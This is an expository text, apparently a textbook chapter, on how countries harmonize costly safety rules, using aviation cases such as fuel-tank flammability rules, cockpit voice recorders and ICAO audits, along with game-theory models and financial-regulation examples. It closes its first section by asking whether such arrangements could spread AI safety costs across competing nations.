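# International Harmonization and Regulatory Arbitrage in Safety-Regulated Industries

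## Why safety costs become an international problem

Governments make firms in many industries spend money on safety. Airlines must equip and maintain aircraft to a set standard, and drug makers must test a medicine before they sell it. A firm's *safety cost* is what it spends, or gives up in speed or performance, to meet such rules. Each government writes rules for its own territory and its own firms, but those firms often compete across borders. Differences between countries' rules can therefore affect who wins customers, where companies set up business and how strict governments are willing to be. Some governments try to make their rules match, while some firms move their business, at least on paper, to wherever the rules are looser.

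### A costly rule on one side of the Atlantic

In July 1996 a Boeing 747 flying as TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. Investigators concluded that fuel vapor in the nearly empty center tank had blown up, but they never found what ignited it. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), later decided that it could not eliminate every possible spark and would have to deal with the vapor. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) required airlines to fit high-risk tanks with equipment that keeps the vapor from exploding. In practice, the equipment feeds nitrogen into the tank until too little oxygen remains for the fuel to burn.

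The rule covered about 2,700 passenger jets already in service and about 2,300 new ones. Retrofitting a Boeing 737 or an Airbus A320 cost about $110,000 if the airline did the work during scheduled maintenance, and every modified jet would then burn slightly more fuel for the rest of its life. The FAA estimated the total cost at $1.012 billion in 2007 dollars, with future costs discounted at 7 percent a year, and the benefits at $657 million. It adopted the rule anyway, arguing that the benefits would exceed the costs if the equipment prevented a single large accident in the first few years.

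The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), as it was then called, reached a different decision about the same tanks. Its *Fuel tank flammability reduction of already certified large aeroplanes* (2014) estimated that retrofitting the 2,104 affected jets flown by European airlines would cost €662 million and prevent an expected 0.22 accidents, or 37 deaths, by 2036. That is €17.9 million per death prevented, against a standard European benchmark of €2 million. EASA dropped the proposal and let the old jets fly without the retrofit until they retired. The FAA's own estimate for retrofits was about $11 million per death prevented, also well above the $5.5 million at which it valued a life, so the two agencies differed less in their calculations than in how they acted on them.

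An A320 on the US register therefore needed the equipment, and an identical A320 on a European register did not.

### Who pays

A US airline might fly a jet retrofitted with a safer tank between New York and London, competing with a European airline that has spent nothing on retrofitting. If the US airline keeps its fares the same, it earns less and its shareholders pay for the tank. It can pass the cost on to customers by raising fares, but some may switch to the European airline, leaving the US airline to bear part of the cost as lost sales.

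A safety rule can hurt a company if its competitors don't bear the same cost, even if the rule is fairly cheap. A billion-dollar rule may shift hardly any business between competitors if it binds them all. US law bars foreign airlines from carrying passengers between two US cities, so all the airlines flying from Chicago to Denver are under the same US safety rules and can pass on the cost without losing passengers to one another. They can't count on this on transatlantic routes, where they compete with foreign airlines that may not bear the same cost.

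The fuel-tank rule was nowhere near expensive enough to do so. By the FAA's figures, retrofitted jets would cost their operators $839 million, before discounting, over 105 million hours of flight with the new equipment. That works out at $8 an hour. Divide it among the 142 people whom the FAA expected to die in an average in-flight explosion, and a seven-hour crossing costs each of them about 40 cents extra. It is hard to believe that many passengers changed airlines over 40 cents, and neither agency reported any lost sales. (The FAA did carry out a trade assessment, but its published summary deals with whether the rule would shut out imports, and leaves aside whether US airlines would lose passengers.)

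Some small firms, though, face costs far above the average. The FAA estimated that the retrofit would cost most of the small airlines it examined less than 2 percent of a year's revenue, but 58 percent for the start-up Eos and 33 percent for another, MAXjet. Both flew business travelers to London in direct competition with European carriers. Those percentages are probably based on revenue from the airlines' first months, and both companies had collapsed before the rule came out, so it did not cause their failure. Still, a firm in that position has good reason to warn its government about foreign competition.

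Governments take such warnings seriously because lost sales differ from the other ways of paying for safety. When customers or shareholders bear the cost, the country that pays also gets the safety. The passenger who pays the extra 40 cents flies on a jet with a safer fuel tank. If that passenger switches to a foreign airline, the country loses the whole fare, along with some wages and tax revenue, and the passenger flies on an unmodified jet. So a government that believes a rule is worth its cost may still prefer to wait until its neighbors adopt the rule too, a standoff that economists model as a game between states. It may also wait without good reason, because firms lose nothing by predicting lost sales, and a regulator can seldom test the prediction before it has to decide.

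Some delays and differences have causes other than foreign competition. EASA rejected the retrofit on cost-effectiveness grounds. A more recent US requirement, for a second barrier that protects the cockpit when the crew opens the door in flight, was delayed for a domestic reason. As the FAA (2022) noted in proposing the rule, a 2018 law required these barriers on new aircraft built for US passenger airlines. According to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Grants Delay for Secondary Flight Deck Barrier Rule*, the airlines' trade group asked for two more years because the FAA had not yet certified any manufacturer's barrier. The FAA granted one year, until August 2026.

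### The basic terms

*Harmonization* means making the rules of different countries the same or equivalent. In the fuel-tank case, EASA adopted limits on tank flammability for new aircraft designs that were similar to the American ones. For jets already flying, it listed agreement with the FAA among its objectives but found that other factors outweighed it. On a scale from −5 to +5, EASA gave retrofitting them +1 for harmonization and −3 for economic impact, and the total was −2 even with the safety score counted three times. Earlier, Boeing, Cathay and several others had asked the FAA to align its rule with those of foreign regulators, and the FAA had replied that it wanted harmonization but would not delay the retrofit to get it.

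Under *mutual recognition*, one country accepts another's certificate or test result in place of its own. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires each member country to accept the airworthiness certificate issued by an aircraft's home country if that country's requirements meet the international minimum. The FAA found no international standard that corresponded to its fuel-tank rule, so an unmodified European jet met the minimum and could keep landing in New York.

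That opens the way to *regulatory arbitrage*, which means arranging where a business is located, registered or licensed so that a laxer rule applies. For example, a US airline might have leased foreign-registered jets and flown them without the nitrogen system. US rules let airlines operate foreign-registered aircraft in some circumstances, and Airbus and the Association of European Airlines asked the FAA to exempt those aircraft from the retrofit, arguing that airlines rarely used the provision. The FAA refused because it did not want a passenger's safety to depend on where the jet was registered.

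In a *race to the bottom*, countries weaken their rules in turn to attract or keep business. For example, one country might waive the fuel-tank retrofit to attract aircraft-leasing companies to its register, and a neighbor might then waive both the retrofit and an annual inspection to win them back. This does not seem to have happened with fuel tanks. Brazil issued its own retrofit rule even though American law did not require it to.

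*Trading up* is the opposite process, in which trade raises standards because exporters must meet the stricter rules of a large market. Airbus, a European manufacturer, had to fit the new equipment to the jets it sold to US airlines, which the FAA forecast would number more than 1,000. From 2012, both Airbus and Boeing built it into every new jet of the affected types, including those for European customers. It is uncertain how much of this the American rule caused, since EASA had recommended the same change and Boeing had already promised to make it.

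### Product rules and process rules

Whether a country can protect its own firms from competitors in countries with laxer rules depends a good deal on the kind of rule it has written. A *product rule* governs the thing sold, such as the US limit on lead in the paint on children's toys. The same laboratory test works on imported and domestic toys, so inspectors can check imports at the port. A *process rule* governs how the thing is made, such as a limit on the waste a dye works may pour into a river. A shirt from a factory that pollutes can be identical to one from a factory that doesn't, so testing shirts at the port won't show which factory made them.

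Who bears the cost depends on whether a rule covers the product or how it is made. A country that enforces a product rule at its border imposes the cost on every seller in its market, foreign or domestic, so its own firms are not at a disadvantage there, though they may still lose sales in other countries. A process rule binds only producers within the country's jurisdiction, so foreign producers can avoid the expense and sell the same shirt for less.

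Importing countries can check how foreign goods are made, but not as simply as they can test a finished product. They can demand certificates or send inspectors to foreign factories, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drug plants. But inspectors need the consent of the factory and usually of its government, and a certificate is only as reliable as the office that issued it. Trade law can also get in the way. In 1991 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade sided with Mexico against a US ban on tuna from fleets that killed too many dolphins, because the fishing method did not affect the tuna as a product. The ruling never became binding, and later decisions gave importing countries more room.

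Real safety regimes mix the two. The requirement to carry a nitrogen system is a product rule, since an inspector can see the hardware on the tarmac, but the duty to recognize foreign certificates limited what the United States could demand of visiting jets. The FAA intended a later fuel-tank rule to cover foreign-operated 777s as well, over the objections of several overseas airlines, according to *FAA Adopts Rule to Reduce Risk of Fuel-Tank Explosions In Boeing 777s* (2020), from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

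Maintaining the hardware is a matter of process, which regulators struggle to verify even at home. In April 2008 the FAA received reports that mechanics had incorrectly carried out an earlier order on wiring in MD-80 jets, so aircraft were flying without the protection their owners were supposed to have installed. A regulator does have one strong means of controlling process, the maker's license. The FAA pointed out that if Boeing moved final assembly of the 737 to another country, the jets would still need the nitrogen system as long as Boeing built them under its US production certificate, and no buyer's government could waive that requirement. Once a foreign airline had the jet in service, the airline's own government would decide whether the system had to stay on.

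### ICAO and ICH

Aviation and medicine depend heavily on process, such as how mechanics maintain a jet or how doctors run a clinical trial, and both industries have built international bodies to agree on common rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency through which governments set standards for civil aviation. The Chicago Convention created it, and it began permanent work in Montreal in 1947. It has 193 member states, nearly every country in the world.

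The International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH) brings drug regulators and industry associations together to write common guidelines on how companies test medicines and document the results. It dates from 1990 and became a nonprofit body under Swiss law in 2015, according to *The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*, a page by IFPMA, the drug makers' international federation. *ICH announces organisational changes* lists the regulators taking part in 2015 as those of Europe, Japan, the United States, Canada and Switzerland. By June 2026, ICH had 25 members and 43 observers, with Nigeria and South Africa among the newest members, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026).

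An AI company that spends months testing a model before release, or holds back a capability because it looks dangerous, also bears a safety cost that a competitor in another country may not. Customers can use a foreign model over the internet, so it never passes through a port where an inspector could examine it, and much of what a regulator might want to check happens during training. The United States and China, the two countries that lead the field, are also rivals. Can the arrangements that spread safety costs across competing nations in other industries do the same for AI?

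## When countries gain by adopting the same rule

Countries agree on some common rules quickly and argue over others for decades. Two models from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explain much of the difference. In a *coordination game*, every country wants a common rule, though they may disagree about which one. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each country does better by being laxer than the rest, so they all end up worse off than if they had all been strict.

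### Agreeing on one standard

American and European regulators used different crash-test dummies even after both had helped design a common one, so makers of cars and air bags had to pass at least two sets of tests (Büthe and Mattli 2010, *Standards for global markets*). Suppose using the same dummy would save each side 3 in testing costs, and whichever side gave up its own dummy would pay 1 to re-equip its laboratories. If both use the American dummy, the United States gains 3 and Europe gains 2. If both use the European one, the figures are reversed, and if each keeps its own, neither gains anything. Each side would prefer that the other switched, but even the side that switches comes out ahead. Once both use the same dummy, neither has a reason to return to separate ones.

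A country can lose by adopting a common rule if switching is expensive. If the common rule brings it a benefit of 3 but switching costs 4, it loses 1 overall and will refuse unless the other side helps to pay. For example, a common electrical plug would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new outlets in many countries. Plugs still differ between countries, and travelers still carry adapters.

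### The gain from being laxer

Now suppose two countries are deciding how strictly to regulate an industry in which their firms compete. The payoffs below combine everything each country cares about, including safety and business. Country A's payoff comes first.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is lax | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax, because its firms take business from B's. If B is lax, A gets 0 by being strict and 1 by being lax. A does better by being lax either way. The same is true for B, so both are lax and get 1, when both could have been strict and gotten 3. A promise to be strict doesn't help, since each would still gain by breaking it.

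Many safety rules don't fit this model, because the country that pays for safety also gets most of the benefit. The US fuel-tank rule added little to the price of a ticket, and the FAA adopted it without waiting for Europe. Raising the payoff for being strict alone from 0 to 2 represents such a case. A country with a lax neighbor then does better by being strict (2 against 1), so at least one of the two will be strict. The fuel-tank outcome looked like this, although EASA's reason for not following the FAA was the cost, not a wish to win business. The dilemma arises only when the business a strict country loses outweighs the safety it gains, or when the benefit goes to everyone regardless of who pays, as with protecting the ozone layer.

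### Shutting out lax countries

Strict countries can change these payoffs by refusing to trade with lax ones. Suppose exclusion lowers a lax country's payoff by 2. A lax country with a strict neighbor then gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by being strict, so two strict countries will both stay strict. (Any penalty above 1 would have this effect, since a country gains 1 by undercutting a strict neighbor.) But two lax countries will also stay lax, because neither excludes the other and a country that turned strict alone would drop from 1 to 0.

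With more countries, the result depends on how many are already strict. If eleven countries each play this game with the other ten, a strict country gets 3 from each strict partner and nothing from a lax one. A lax country gets 2 from each strict partner, after the penalty, and 1 from each lax one. A country with four strict partners gets 12 by being strict and 14 by being lax, so it stays lax. With six strict partners, it gets 18 by being strict and 16 by being lax, so it becomes strict. The tipping point is five strict partners, where either choice gets it 15.

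Excluded countries may retaliate. If each lax partner can inflict a loss of 1 on a strict country, six strict partners are no longer enough (14 against 16), and it takes seven (18 against 17). *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) showed more generally that retaliation raises the tipping point and can make exclusion useless.

One remedy is a treaty that takes effect only after enough countries have joined. In the eleven-country example without retaliation, a threshold of seven members would guarantee each member six strict partners. A country could then sign early without the risk of being nearly the only strict country.

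Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with students in Germany, who played for money in groups of five. Players could contribute to a common good, and the group could link trade to contributing, so that those who did not contribute lost trade. Under one rule, a single player could impose the link on the whole group. Under another, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it, and everyone who voted for it had to contribute. When trade was worth relatively little, all 20 groups under the single-player rule tried the link, but fewer than half cooperated. Under the voting rule, only three-quarters of the groups tried it, and those groups succeeded. Groups that failed under the single-player rule rarely recovered. In 15 of 18 cases, they failed again or gave up on the link. Five students with identical payoffs are a crude stand-in for governments, but the experiment suggests that a badly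 prepared attempt at exclusion can be worse than a late one.

The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It bans members from trading these chemicals, known as CFCs, with non-members. As more countries joined, the market open to the rest shrank until staying out made little sense, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. India, which had been planning to expand its CFC production, resisted at first. Rich countries also helped poorer ones pay to move away from CFCs, so the trade ban was not the only incentive to join.

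Exclusion has its own problems. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Governments can also use safety as a pretext for protecting their own firms. In 1986 a Japanese safety association adopted a standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met, arguing that Japanese snow was different. It withdrew the standard after the United States and European governments began a trade dispute, but by then the ski season was effectively over.

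### Treaties that enforce themselves

No world government exists to force countries to join a treaty or stay in it, so a lasting treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving. Barrett (1998) worked out in *A Theory of International Cooperation* how hard this condition is to meet when members cannot exclude outsiders from the benefits.

The payoffs from the student experiment show why. Each country can keep 5 or give it up to produce a benefit of 2 for every country, including itself. Three contributors get 6 each. If one leaves, the other two would get only 4 each by contributing, so they stop too. The country that left then gets 5 instead of 6, so it has a reason to stay. Four contributors get 8 each, but if one leaves, the other three still do better by contributing. The country that left keeps its 5 and gets 6 from the others' contributions,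 for a total of 11. A treaty of four therefore shrinks to three, and so does any larger one. Even with 200 countries, only three would stay in the treaty, although each country would get 400 if all of them contributed.

All 200 countries would stay only if the departure of one would make the other 199 give up on the treaty, and they would do that only if it had barely been worth having. Barrett concluded that a self-enforcing treaty can hold nearly every country only when the total gains are small. He also found that persuading countries to take part is harder than making members comply. A cheating member can do no more harm to the others than if it had left the treaty, so a penalty large enough to keep countries in is also large enough to make them comply, provided that members can detect cheating.

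Barrett contrasted the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no comparable penalty for staying out. He did not think negotiating skill alone could fix this, because the payoffs have to make the threat of a penalty believable.

### Who decides, and whose rule wins

In these games the countries are equals, but in most industries a few are much larger than the rest. The political scientist Beth Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, studied finance, which the United States and Britain dominated. She assumed that the United States adopts a financial rule for domestic reasons and keeps it even if smaller countries don't follow. The outcome then depends on whether those countries gain by copying the rule and on how much they harm the United States if they don't copy it. She compared four cases from the 1980s and 1990s.

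| Rule | Do others gain by copying it? | Is the United States harmed if they don't? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital for banks | Yes, because other banks distrust weakly regulated ones | Yes, because bank failures spread | The rule spread widely, mostly through market pressure |
| Controls on money laundering | No, because secrecy attracts deposits | Yes, because it supports crime | Slow, partial change under political pressure |
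| Accounting for listed companies | Yes, because companies want to sell shares in New York | Very little | Foreign companies adopted US rules on their own |
| Sharing information on securities fraud | No | Somewhat | Many agreements between pairs of countries |

The capital rules began as an agreement between the United States and Britain. In 1987 the central bankers of a group of rich countries adopted them in Basel, Switzerland, and the rules became known as the Basel rules. By 1994 all 129 countries in one survey had some capital requirement, and 92 percent used a method like Basel's. Those figures cover only formal rules, and Simmons cautioned that it was too early to judge how well countries would apply them.

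Money laundering is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma. The fewer countries that offer secret accounts, the more each of them can earn from doing so. The United States and its allies therefore set up the Financial Action Task Force to review national laws and embarrass or blacklist countries that fell short. Turkey changed its laws after the task force sanctioned it, but many other governments resisted.

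Simmons found that the race to the bottom explained little of this, because a financial center as large as New York can keep its rules even when smaller rivals undercut them. She also found that most harmonization in finance came less from bargaining than from decisions by the dominant centers, and everyone else had to adjust. Her approach is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance because, as she acknowledged, it is hard to predict how much harm another country's laxity will do. It fitted the agreements on securities fraud worst. She had expected little harmonization there, but US regulators had signed more than 90 such agreements by the end of 1997.

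Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, went further in a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, arguing that agreement among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. He defined great powers as governments that regulate very large markets, which at the time meant the United States and the European Union. David Vogel calls the pull of such markets on foreign firms the California effect, and Anu Bradford calls it the Brussels effect. Drezner argued that great powers can get other countries to follow the rules they agree on. Without such agreement, he expects rival standards, or "sham standards" that governments sign and then ignore. China's market has since made it a great power in this sense, so an agreement now needs its consent too.

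In a reply in Cato Unbound (2007), Ann Florini said that Drezner badly overstated his case and neglected companies, civil society groups and other states. Büthe and Mattli offer more specific evidence against him. They studied ISO and IEC, the two private bodies that produce most international product standards. In 2001 and 2002 they surveyed firms in five industries in the United States and four European countries, and received 1,385 responses. If market size decided whose standard won, American and European firms should have done about equally well. But 93 percent of European firms thought that standards should be set first and foremost at the international level, compared with 52 percent of American firms, and American firms more often reported that proposed standards differed from their existing practices.

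Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how each side organizes standards work at home. European countries usually have a single national standards body, which passes on news of a proposal early and presents one national position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies, which treat such news as a commercial asset. By the last stage when firms could still influence a standard, 83 percent of European firms typically knew about it, compared with less than 70 percent of American ones.

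The survey measures firms' own impressions, and it mostly covers voluntary standards on which nearly everyone gains from agreement. It therefore provides little evidence about cases where a great power would prefer no agreement, which is where Drezner's argument is strongest. His theory is more useful for predicting whether countries will reach an effective rule, and Büthe and Mattli's for predicting the content of a technical standard.

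### The case for keeping rules different

A common rule can be a bad one. In *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, Roberta Romano (2019) argued that the Basel rules helped spread the 2008 financial crisis. The rules made it advantageous for banks to hold securities built from pools of loans, including risky American mortgages, and because they applied almost everywhere, banks almost everywhere bought these securities. In early 2007 commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of dollar-funded short-term debt backed by such assets, of which banks outside the United States sponsored $412 billion. When American borrowers began to default, the losses and panic spread across borders. Romano argued that if countries had set different capital rules, their banks would probably not all have made the same mistake.

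She also objected that shared rules are slow to change. Financial firms keep creating new products, and a rule that worked when regulators adopted it may later do harm, but revising it requires many governments to agree again. Countries with different rules can experiment and learn from each other's results. White, an economist who studied competition between financial regulators, described a related worry that harmonization can entrench rules that were inefficient from the start.

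Supporters of harmonization can reply that the problem was the content of the Basel rules, and that countries writing their own might have made the same error. Romano also reports that banks moved loans off their books to avoid capital requirements, which suggests that the rules covered too little as well as too much. Regulatory experiments are most useful when the country that runs them bears the consequences, but a failing bank can damage banks abroad. Büthe and Mattli accept that uniform product standards can stifle innovation, but report that economic historians judge their overall effect to have been overwhelmingly beneficial.

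The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Romano concedes that diversity has drawbacks and asks for a modest amount of it, along with regular updates to the global rules. Her earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, proposed a way to let countries depart from the Basel rules while keeping the overall system. Regulators can also experiment above a common minimum, as the FAA did when it went beyond the international aviation standard on fuel tanks.

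### Four conditions for a common safety rule

These models and cases point to four conditions that help countries adopt a costly safety rule and keep to it. An industry may not need them all. If the first is strong enough, countries may follow the rule without any threat, but in a prisoner's dilemma they need both the second and the third.

1. Countries share a gain from uniformity, such as avoiding duplicate tests or selling in each other's markets.
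2. Strict countries have the power to exclude lax ones, at a cost greater than what laxity earns, and enough of them are willing to use it.
3. They can verify compliance. In the two-country example, if a strict country detects a lax one only a third of the time, the expected penalty falls from 2 to about 0.67, which is less than the 1 that the lax country gains. It has to catch the lax country more than half the time.
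4. Few users are exempt. If a government applies the rule to everyone except its most important user, its rivals have a reason to do the same, and the danger may remain where it is greatest.

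## How aviation standards are set, audited and enforced

Civil aviation comes closer than most industries to meeting the conditions for a common safety rule. An airline that lands in thirty countries benefits greatly from equipping its jets to one specification instead of thirty. Any country can bar a foreign airline from its airspace, and ICAO sends auditors to check how well governments supervise their own airlines. The main exemption is also fairly clear, since the Chicago Convention does not apply to military, customs and police aircraft.

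ICAO calls its rules *Standards and Recommended Practices*, or SARPs. Members must follow a standard or notify ICAO that their own rule differs, but they need only try to follow a recommended practice. ICAO manages more than 12,000 SARPs, most of them in 19 annexes to the Convention, on subjects from pilots' licenses to runway lights.

### One standard, from proposal to cockpit

A cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' conversation and other sounds, such as stall warnings, and records over the oldest audio when its memory is full. For years the usual limit was two hours. That is enough after most crashes, because the recorder loses power and stops, but it is often too little when the aircraft lands safely and keeps flying.

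In July 2017, an Air Canada A320 approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was, the cockpit voice recorder had erased the audio of the approach. Investigators also had no cockpit audio from Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737 whose door plug blew out in January 2024. That loss led the FAA to issue a safety alert on preserving recordings (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*).

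ICAO had adopted a remedy in 2016, a standard requiring a 25-hour recorder on commercial aircraft that weigh more than 27,000 kg at takeoff and were built after January 1, 2021. A group of experts usually drafts such a standard and sends it to the Air Navigation Commission, a 19-member technical body, which asks governments and industry to comment, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*. The commission revises the draft and passes it to the ICAO Council, whose 36 member states can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. The process typically takes about two years. The new standard then takes effect unless a majority of all ICAO members object.

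A standard binds governments, and an airline has to comply only when a national law or regulation requires it to. The European Union wrote the 25-hour requirement for cockpit voice recorders into its law in 2015, before ICAO had formally adopted it. The United States took longer. Its accident investigators recommended the change in 2018, the FAA proposed a rule in December 2023, and Congress imposed the requirement itself in May 2024, for large aircraft built at least a year later. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) completed the rule, ten years after ICAO's vote.

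Cost can hardly explain the delay. The FAA estimated that a 25-hour recorder adds at most $5,209 to the price of a new aircraft, or $6.6 million a year for the industry. Preventing five deaths in 20 years would justify the cost. Pilots' unions objected that employers or prosecutors might misuse the longer recordings, but the FAA decided the safety benefit outweighed this concern.

Manufacturers such as Bombardier, Embraer and Gulfstream had a different complaint, that the American rule also covers aircraft below 27,000 kg. ICAO and Europe had not covered these aircraft, so their makers had not yet certified them with the new recorders. The FAA gave them three years. It did not see this obstacle for heavier aircraft, because their makers already had to meet the international standard.

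### The right to differ

The FAA intends to "file a difference" with ICAO because its recorder rule covers more aircraft than the ICAO standard does. Countries don't need permission to depart from a standard, but Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires them to notify ICAO if their rules are stricter or looser. When ICAO amends a standard, a country that won't follow the amendment has 60 days to notify ICAO, which then informs the other members.

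Article 33, the mutual-recognition rule that let unmodified European jets keep landing in New York, prevents this from being an enormous loophole. Countries must accept each other's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licenses only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. American certificates still qualify when the United States requires more recorders than ICAO does. If a country licensed airline pilots after half the required training, those pilots could fly at home, but other countries could refuse to recognize their licenses, and the pilots would need special permission to fly into each of those countries.

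The arrangement works less well against a government that adopts ICAO's wording, files no difference and then fails to enforce its own law, because its certificates look as valid as any other state's. Some governments also fail to keep their written rules up to date. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that a third of member states struggled to set up thorough procedures for keeping their laws and regulations in line with the annexes.

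### Auditing governments

ICAO began its audit program in 1999, after the number of accidents had risen for several years and growing traffic could push it higher. The auditors examine national aviation authorities, not individual airlines, and organize their questions by eight "critical elements" of a working oversight system. The table gives the average score on each element for the 159 countries with results under ICAO's current audit method.

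| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. An authority with staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

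Each question also belongs to one of eight audit areas: legislation, organization, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services, and airports. The edition that auditors used in 2024 had 790 questions. A country's *effective implementation* score, or EI, is the percentage of applicable questions on which ICAO finds it satisfactory. A country that builds no aircraft, for example, can skip the questions about approving aircraft designs. If 700 questions apply to it and it satisfies the auditors on 490, its EI is 70 percent.

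Every question counts equally in the overall score, so two countries can both have an EI of 70 percent even though one keeps poor training records and the other rarely inspects its airlines. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score from the questions that matter most to flight safety. It also issues a stronger warning, the *significant safety concern*, when a government lets an airline or other license holder keep operating without meeting minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO publishes these concerns.

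The global average EI rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024, and ICAO put it at 69 percent for 2025. The three weakest elements in 2025 were resolving safety problems, having enough qualified staff, and carrying out surveillance. The staffing score has risen by almost 15 percentage points since 2014, while the score for resolving safety problems has risen by only 2.

Governments have made more progress in building oversight systems than in using them. Between 2014 and 2024, the average score rose by 9.6 points on the first five elements, which cover laws, staff and guidance, but by only 3.7 points on licensing, surveillance and resolving problems. Countries in western and central Africa averaged 83 percent for having an aviation law, above the 69 percent in Asia and the Pacific, but only 36 percent for resolving the safety problems they identify.

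Countries do not always keep their gains. Comparing successive audits from 2014 to 2024, ICAO counted 50 cases in which a country's score rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of 15. Some scores may also be out of date. ICAO's *Insight* (2026), a newsletter about the audits, reports 20 audit activities in 2025 and seven postponements. At that pace, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach all 193 members once. An ICAO deputy director has suggested looking into time limits for old results.

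### Who punishes a lax country

ICAO can do little to a government that ignores its auditors. Its Council can report the government to the other members and rule on disputes about the Convention. A country that defied a final ruling would lose its vote at ICAO, but another country has to bring the dispute first. *Enhancing the Enforcement Powers of ICAO in Aviation Safety and Security* (Aquilina, 2024) reports that no country has ever brought one over a failure to meet a standard. It proposes letting ICAO's secretary general bring such cases, which would require amending the Convention.

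The serious penalties come from countries that control access to large markets. Under Article 6 of the Convention, a scheduled airline needs a country's permission to fly there. The United States began using this power systematically in 1992, seven years before ICAO's first audits. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a team that includes inspectors and a lawyer usually spends about a week with a foreign aviation authority, working through a checklist based on the same eight critical elements. A country gets a Category 1 rating if it meets ICAO's standards on all eight, and Category 2 if it fails on any of them.

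Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer FAA surveillance, but cannot add more. Those that don't already serve the United States can't start. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* allows one exception, for flights using an aircraft and crew hired from an airline in a Category 1 country. That country's regulator, which the FAA trusts, then oversees the flights.

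The FAA rates a country's regulator, so a downgrade hurts careful airlines as well as careless ones. This gives the country's best airlines a reason to press their government for better oversight. The FAA also judges foreign authorities by ICAO's standards, not by American rules, so a downgrade is harder to dismiss as protection for American airlines.

The European Union can be harsher. Since 2006 the European Commission has used the EU Air Safety List to ban or restrict foreign airlines it considers unsafe. The Commission can list a single airline or every airline that a country's authority has certified, and a ban stops existing flights as well as new ones. In 2007 it banned all of Indonesia's airlines. It let Garuda, the national carrier, return in 2009 but did not clear the last of the others until 2018.

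### Two downgrades

In April 2019 the FAA assessed Malaysia's aviation authority, which had held a Category 1 rating since 2003, and in November it lowered the rating to Category 2. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA said the lower rating meant the authority was deficient in one or more areas, such as technical expertise, trained personnel, record keeping or inspection procedures. The FAA emphasized that it was not judging any individual airline.

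The downgrade had little immediate effect. AirAsia X, the only Malaysian airline flying to the United States, could continue its route to Honolulu through Osaka. Malaysian airlines could not add new US routes until the FAA restored Category 1 in October 2022. The downgrade embarrassed Malaysia, but it is hard to say how much business the country lost because the pandemic had stopped most long-haul travel for much of that time.

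Mexico had much more to lose when the FAA downgraded it in May 2021. Americans were returning to Mexican beaches in large numbers, and US airlines could freely add flights to meet the demand, but Mexican airlines could not add any. US airlines also had to stop selling seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own names, which hurt Aeromexico's partnership with Delta. Mexico amended its aviation law in 2023 and, with technical help from the FAA, regained Category 1 that September.

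For Mexico, the lost business clearly outweighed whatever the government had saved by being lax, though it still took more than two years to fix the problems. A country whose airlines fly only at home and to a few neighbors has little to fear from US or EU regulators. It may still lose some tourists, because passengers often avoid airlines and destinations with a bad safety reputation, according to Aquilina.

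### Do better scores mean fewer deaths?

In *International standardization compliance in aviation*, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) examined whether countries' airline fatality rates were related to their compliance with ICAO standards. They found a relationship, but fatality rates also varied with a country's GDP and population. In a master's thesis with the same title, Spence (2013) had reported that fatality rates fell as compliance rose, a statistically significant result regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its airline industry.

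That is some evidence against the simplest rival explanation, that rich countries have both better regulators and fewer crashes. But a correlation across countries can't show that raising a country's score would save lives there. A competent government may run a good aviation authority and also maintain good runways, radar and weather services, which would reduce crashes regardless of inspections. GDP captures such differences only roughly. Fatal accidents are also so rare that one crash can greatly change a country's record. Worldwide, ICAO counted four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten in 2024, yet deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one accident killed 260 people.

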